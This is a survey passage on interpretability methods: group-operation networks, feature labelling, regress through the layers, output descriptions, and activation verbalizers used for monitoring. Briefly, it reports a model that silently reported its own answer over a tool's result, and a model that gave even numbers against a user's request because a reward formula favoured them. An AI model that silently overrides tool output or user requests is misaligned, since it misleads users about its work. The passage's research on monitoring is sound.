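Both accounts predict much the same output, so the scores could not distinguish between them. Two shuffles are in the same coset of the relevant kind whenever they put a given card in the same place. The number of cosets that *ab* and *c* share is therefore the number of cards they put in the same place, and the standard representation gives that number minus one.

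Stander and colleagues found better evidence for cosets in the output weights. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. For neurons of different but closely related subgroups, such as the one that fixes card 1 and the one that fixes card 2, the correlation was about zero, although these neurons often belong to the same representation. The researchers also altered the networks in several ways and got the results they expected from the coset account.

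In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these alterations on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't use the coset method.

| Alteration | Accuracy on shuffles of five cards | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
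|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same, so they can't show that a network uses cosets. They could have counted against the coset account if they had come out differently.

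Wu and colleagues then looked more closely at the weights and found a structure that accounts for both earlier descriptions. It is easiest to picture with four cards, where each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its corners onto one another. For five cards, the standard representation moves five evenly spaced points in four dimensions in the same way. Each neuron's activation depends on two of these points:

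activation = ReLU(v·p − v·q)

The first shuffle determines the point *p*, the second determines *q*, and *v* is a fixed direction. Since *p* can only be one of five points, v·p takes at most five values, one for each coset. In the earlier example, these are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The quantity v·p is also a weighted sum of the entries in the representation's matrix. Both earlier accounts were therefore right about single neurons but did not explain how the neurons fit together. A complete set has a neuron for every pair of points, and all of them use the same *v*.

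This also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. The networks learned the sign-standard representation less often than the standard one, although both use 4 by 4 matrices. The sign-standard representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs about a network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the difference can't reverse a lead of more than 3, the real network must answer correctly. If the difference could reverse a lead of 12, the calculation doesn't establish whether the real network answers correctly. Running the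 network on all 14,400 questions would also establish its accuracy, but a program based on a good account should take less time.

For all 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0%. The account based on points gave a guarantee of nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, in about a third of the time needed to run every question. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not fit the account based on points, because *v* varied between neurons or some pairs of points were missing. Wu and colleagues did not write a separate program for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

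The coset account's 0% doesn't prove it wrong, since a less conservative program might have guaranteed more, and all the networks did have the property that Stander and colleagues described. The proofs are strong evidence for the newer account in the half of the networks where they succeed, but the other half still lack a complete explanation. Later work still describes these networks in terms of representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the representations they use vary with the random seed, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses mathematically how training produces them.

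The first two groups studied weights as well as responses, so this case did not test inspection alone. It is still evidence against the reply that more varied data will settle a cluster's meaning, because the data here were complete. Researchers could agree on how a neuron responded to every input and still disagree about its function. Progress came from comparing the neurons' input weights with their output weights and with the weights of other neurons.

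### A test that inspection could pass

The most convincing evidence for inspection comes from predicting responses to new inputs. The comma test on the feature for semicolons in citations needed only the feature's activations, as did the test that separated "Hates" from other verbs. *Position* (2026) argues that all explanations should be tested this way, on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the alternatives. For the cluster of people holding fish, such inputs could include a fish on a plate and a person holding a bottle.

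A fair test would have two groups of people name the same clusters. One group would see only members and non-members, drawn from several collections, including examples at every distance from the centroid and non-members from neighbouring clusters. The other would also see the connections to the previous layer. Both groups would then predict how new inputs behave, including inputs designed to distinguish between the most likely names. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a suitable format for features of image networks, in which GPT-5.6-Terra picks which of two images activates a feature more. The paper compares explanations that show only the images that activate the feature most with explanations that also show those that activate it least.

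If the first group predicted as well as the second, even on a kind of data that neither had seen, inspection would be enough to establish what those clusters respond to. The trial should include a randomised copy of the network, to show which names would have worked even if the network had not been trained. The trial would still compare only names that somebody had proposed. For example, both groups could easily give the character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku a plausible but wrong name, and the trial would reveal the error only if someone thought to change where the lines break.

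## Whether connections settle the meaning or pass the question down a layer

Connections describe a unit in terms of earlier units, but the earlier units need names too. In the example of the sevens, the weights showed that a unit depends on a bar detector and hardly at all on a stroke detector. Somebody had to name the bar detector first, probably by looking at images that activate it. If it responds to any horizontal line near the top of an image, the later unit will also respond to fives, and "the bar of a seven" is too narrow a name for either. Checking the bar detector by its own connections raises the same question about the units that feed it, so each explanation is only as clear as the explanation of the units before it.

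### What happens at the input

Anyone who relies on connections can reply that the regress ends at the network's input. The input is pixels for an image network and tokens for a language model, and nobody has to guess what those are. Dunefsky and colleagues reached this end point when they listed the tokens for one first-layer feature, including "owsky" and "chenko".

That list still needs a name. "European surnames" and "the last parts of surnames" both fit it, and a reader has to choose between them by looking for what the tokens have in common, as with any list of members. Unlike a set of example texts, though, the list covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on which texts a researcher collected.

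The regress would matter less if units closer to the input were easier to name, but this is only partly true in language models. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that the early layers of Gemma-2-2B have many features that respond reliably to particular tokens, yet descriptions of early features scored slightly worse than those of late ones. They connect the lower scores with the number of features active at once, which is 70 to 88 in layers 0 to 7 and 13 to 41 in layers 18 to 25.

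Errors in labels can also build up from layer to layer. Suppose that each label depends on one label in the previous layer, that a tenth of the labels based on a correct label are wrong, and that every label based on a wrong label is also wrong. A researcher could reduce these errors by testing each label before using it in the next layer. Suppose also, as in the table, that the test rejects 80% of wrong labels and no correct ones, and that clusters depending on a rejected label go unlabeled.

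| Layers from the input | Right, with no test | Still labelled, with a test | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 61% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 36% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | 13% | 97% |

Testing keeps the surviving descriptions accurate, but features whose descriptions fail are left without one. WeightLens, which passes descriptions up through the layers and tests them on the way, left about two thirds of Gemma's features undescribed. Real features have several sources and a direct link to the vocabulary, so one missing description doesn't necessarily prevent later features from being described. But the WeightLens test can only remove tokens that don't belong, not restore missing ones, which is how the matplotlib feature ended up with the description "receptor".

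Approximation errors can accumulate even if every label is right. For example, using transcoders in all the earlier layers made the "caught" feature distinguish less clearly between two uses of the word.

### Causes outside the previous layer

In a transformer, going back only one layer may miss the cause of a feature's activation. The two largest contributions to the "all" feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B came from the token's embedding, which enters the residual stream before any layer runs, and from a feature in layer 18. Examining only the features of layer 19 would have missed both.

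The residual stream just before layer 20 contains everything the feature reads on that token, so clusters of the stream might well separate "all" from other words. But the stream is a running total, so its clusters don't show which layer added which part. Links between individual features do show this, though finding them takes a much longer search, through some 320,000 candidates (about 16,000 features in each of 20 earlier layers).

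Attention adds sources at other positions in the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues calculate the contribution that an earlier token *s* makes, through one attention head, to a feature on token *t*:

contribution = A(t, s) × (e · W·r_s)

A(t, s) is how strongly the head attends from *t* to *s*, r_s is the residual stream at *s*, W is the head's fixed matrix and *e* is the feature's encoder vector. If the product of r_s, W and *e* is 5 and the attention is 0.6, the token contributes 3. With an attention of 0.1, it would contribute only 0.5. The attention is an input to the formula, and it depends on the streams at both tokens. To explain why the head attended to *s*, a researcher would have to trace two more vectors back through the network.

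The number of possible sources grows with the feature's layer and its token's position. In a model with eight heads per layer, a feature in layer 20 can receive information through the heads of layers 0 to 20, or 168 heads. If the feature is on the 50th token, each head can draw on 50 positions, which makes 8,400 combinations of head and token. These sources matter for features such as L12F619, the feature for things that a text has already introduced. Almost any word could activate it, and the evidence for its meaning is in the earlier words that the heads attended to. The previous layer's features on the same token might show only what kind of word the token is.

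PathFinder and *Cluster Paths* avoid this problem because they assign each whole input to one cluster per layer. A flow diagram for clusters of tokens would need bands between positions as well as between layers.

### Many readings of one small network

Even without these complications, tracing a network's connections back to known inputs may not lead to a single interpretation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

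They first listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each by itself. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. The researchers then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, interpreting each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose inputs were the neurons already interpreted in the layer before. A reading was valid if its gates matched the neurons' activations throughout. This is the most favourable case for tracing meaning back through the layers, because the meaning of the inputs is certain. The average circuit still had 535.8 valid readings, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

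A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two neurons in the first hidden layer each add up the two inputs. The rest of the network depends only on the sum of their activations, *s*, and computes

output = s/2 − ReLU(s − 2)

| Inputs | Activation of each neuron | s | Output | On if activation is at least 1 | On if activation is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
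| One is 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | On | Off |
| Both 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | On | On |

A neuron with a threshold of 1 acts as OR, and one with a threshold of 2 acts as AND. XOR is "OR but not AND". A researcher can therefore call one neuron OR and the other AND, or swap the names, and both readings fit all the inputs.

An intervention refutes both readings. If both inputs are 1 and the researcher sets the "OR" neuron to 0, the "OR but not AND" reading predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1 because *s* is now 2. The same thing happens with the names exchanged. A better description is that each neuron counts the inputs and the next layer adds the counts, but a method that allows only on and off can't express this. For about half of the networks, the dispute over shuffles ended similarly, with a fuller description that covered both earlier ones.

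Interventions can support more than one interpretation, however. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could implement it. To test a candidate, they replaced the activations at that place with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed, with a total of 159 ways to locate them in the network, all with perfect scores.

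As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

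Such counts overstate how much researchers would disagree in practice, because two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, as do two copies of the same algorithm in different places. Training one network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of readings, up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its units, so it may allow fewer readings, though nobody can count the readings in a model that large. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but want a demonstration of why it would.

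A cluster may have no single right explanation, and that may not always matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but lead to the same predictions. Similarly, if two names for a cluster led to the same predictions for every input and every intervention, a researcher who only wants to predict or control the network could use either. The names discussed so far lead to different predictions. For example, "dumbbell" and "dumbbell with arm" differ on a dumbbell lying on the floor. But both names could pass every test run so far, which would make it hard to choose between them.

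### What a unit does to the output

Tracing a unit's sources, however far back, explains only what activates it. Some researchers argue that its meaning also depends on how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When active, it makes words related to war more likely. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

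They describe features from the output side with two methods. The first multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores, which gives a list of the tokens the feature promotes directly. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random text snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

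To test whether a description captured a feature's effect on the output, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. Another model picked the set of texts that best matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing right. Descriptions based on outputs did better on this test, while those based on activating examples were better at predicting what activates a feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30%. Combining the methods did best overall, and on Gemma-2 it improved both scores by 6 to 10% over the best single method.

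The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, using only features whose descriptions had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature in the second row activates on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent called DAFI and found a larger difference, with 70.7% of features that had reliable labels at both ends having different meanings at the input and the output. The two studies sorted features into different categories, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But both suggest that a feature's name is often incomplete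 even when it correctly describes what activates the feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that L21F91, feature 91 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B's transcoders, is active on words like "on" and on certain verbs. After "shall be conducted on", the feature helps to produce "the basis of". After "A new mechanism of tunnelling at macroscopic distances is proposed", it contributes to "based on" in the next sentence. Someone who saw only the activating words might call it a preposition feature. Its connections to earlier layers might also show that the "on" follows a word such as "conducted". The feature's main role becomes apparent only from the phrases it promotes.

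Looking at a feature's outputs can also show that it has a meaning when no text in the collection activates it. SAEs contain such "dead" features, which make up as much as 29% of the features in some of Gemma-2's SAEs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts based on the tokens that dead features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of those tested in the residual stream and 9% of those tested in MLP layers. A single token after the marker that opens the text was enough to activate most of the features they revived.

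Output descriptions also have limits. They are limited to what tokens can express, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly for features that track position, such as the character counters in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amplifying a feature far beyond its usual strength may also produce effects that it doesn't have on ordinary text. Unless a feature acts directly on the output, its effect passes through later features, so naming it by its effects can start another regress, this time forward through the layers.

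### An experiment to choose between names

The cluster of people holding fish shows how a researcher could combine these kinds of evidence. The cluster could be named "fish", "person" or "person holding a fish". Each name implies how a unit active on the cluster should respond to new photographs, and to changes in the earlier channels it would rely on if the name were right. The table gives these predictions. In the last two rows, the photograph shows a person with a fish, and the researcher holds some of the earlier channels at their average activation and leaves the others alone.

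| Test | "Fish" | "Person" | "Person holding a fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish on a plate | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Person holding a bottle | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Fish channels held at average | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| Person channels held at average | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |

No two columns are the same, so the results can eliminate at least two of the names. They might eliminate all three, for instance if the unit responds to hands. The researcher should write down the predictions before running the tests, and also change some unrelated channels by a similar amount to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

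The regress returns in the last two rows, because the researcher has to know which channels detect people. Editing the photograph is a check that doesn't depend on the channels' labels. If painting out the person and holding the "person" channels at average have the same effect on the unit, that supports the channels' labels too. If only painting out the person has an effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong channels, or the information may reach the unit by another route. The researcher can therefore test the channels' labels and the unit's label together, without first labeling everything back to the pixels.

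Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used a similar procedure on two features in an Anthropic model. Both features were active on "green" in the prompt "What is the color of grass?", both promoted mostly tokens related to green, and their strongest examples looked alike. Inhibiting Feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A had no effect. They then ranked the later features that each one connects to, using TWERA, which weights links by how often features are active together. Feature A connected to features for web page colour codes, and Feature B connected to features for naming colours in various languages.

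This suggested that Feature A stands for green as a code, so inhibiting it should also affect the answer to a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited Feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is better evidence than the original examples because the prediction came from the connections and could have failed. The post does not report how inhibiting Feature B affects the hex answer, which would complete the comparison.

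In a wider test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in ten groups of three to five by how likely each was to change a given answer. The features in a group looked alike, but only one had the effect. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random ranking would average 0.5. Given only each feature's strongest examples, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446. Adding the later features it connects to instead improved it to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. Connections helped more than promoted tokens, but Opus was still often wrong, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary. The test used connections to later features, so the results don't show how much connections to earlier ones would help.

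Other recent studies concentrate on inputs that separate rival names. DAFI has a language model write prompts that should activate a feature and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but should not. Liu and colleagues combine the shares of correct results on the two kinds of prompt:

input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

A label that is too broad might correctly predict every activating prompt (Act = 1) but only half of the boundary prompts (Bnd = 0.5). It would score 0.67, lower than the two values' average of 0.75. DAFI's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that also writes and tests several hypotheses about a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) similarly ranks competing explanations and uses the results to write new ones. These agents can run many more tests than a person,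 but they can compare only the labels they generate. DAFI intervenes on the feature itself, not on the earlier units that feed it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses edited images to test whether features in a driving model respond to what the camera shows or only to the car's intended route. The researchers changed a traffic light from green to red and kept the car's past movement and intended route the same. A few features changed sharply, which shows that they depend on the scene, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. The edit doesn't show whether those features stand for a red light, a reason to stop or the colour red. Distinguishing between these would require further edits, such as adding a red shop sign.

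Interventions on SAE features need an additional control. An SAE never reproduces an activation vector exactly, so replacing the vector with an edited reconstruction both makes the intended edit and loses whatever the SAE missed. Comparing the result with that of an unedited reconstruction would separate the two effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also warns that an effect supports a causal claim about the edit but does not necessarily explain the unedited network. For example, inhibiting a "green" feature might change an answer by disrupting a calculation to which the feature normally contributes little.

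### Translating activations into text

Some researchers now avoid naming units one at a time. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect activations directly. Investigating unwanted behaviour also often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

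*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to read activations by translating them into text with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries that another Claude model wrote, because without this step the text could degenerate into nonsense that the reconstructor could still use.

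After training, the reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. This alone is weak evidence that the text is true, since k-means reached similar figures on a small model without using any words. Editing the text is a more informative test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to continue a rhyme that ends in "grab it", the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time. It may also have just made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained that word.

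A second experiment avoids that problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference to the model. Odd answers became much more common, even though the edit added no request for odd numbers. This supports the verbalizer's description of what the model had represented. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not recur through Anthropic's public service.

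The verbalizer's text also contains false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than specific ones, and claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. A fluent description can therefore score well on the training objective and still contain errors, just as a cluster can pass a test even though its name is wrong.

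Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they need other evidence to check claims about what the model is computing. Connections can supply some of that evidence. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had set the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without comment. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph, which traces contributions between features, supported this. It showed that the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to the "ends in 91" features at an earlier position than to the tool's result.

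Without such a check, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something from the activation that the original model never worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that the method handles one activation at a time and can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model uses. A researcher could use the verbalizer to name an ambiguous cluster by giving it the members' activations and looking for recurring themes. The researcher would still need interventions and tracing to find out whether the network uses the named property and how the earlier layers compute it.

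Another recent method uses clusters without naming them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, wanted to improve a fixed linear map that reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. They clustered the layer's activations, fitted a separate map for each cluster and combined the maps with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor results. The combined map recovers intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. It is useful if its readings are correct, even if no one can say what the clusters have in common.
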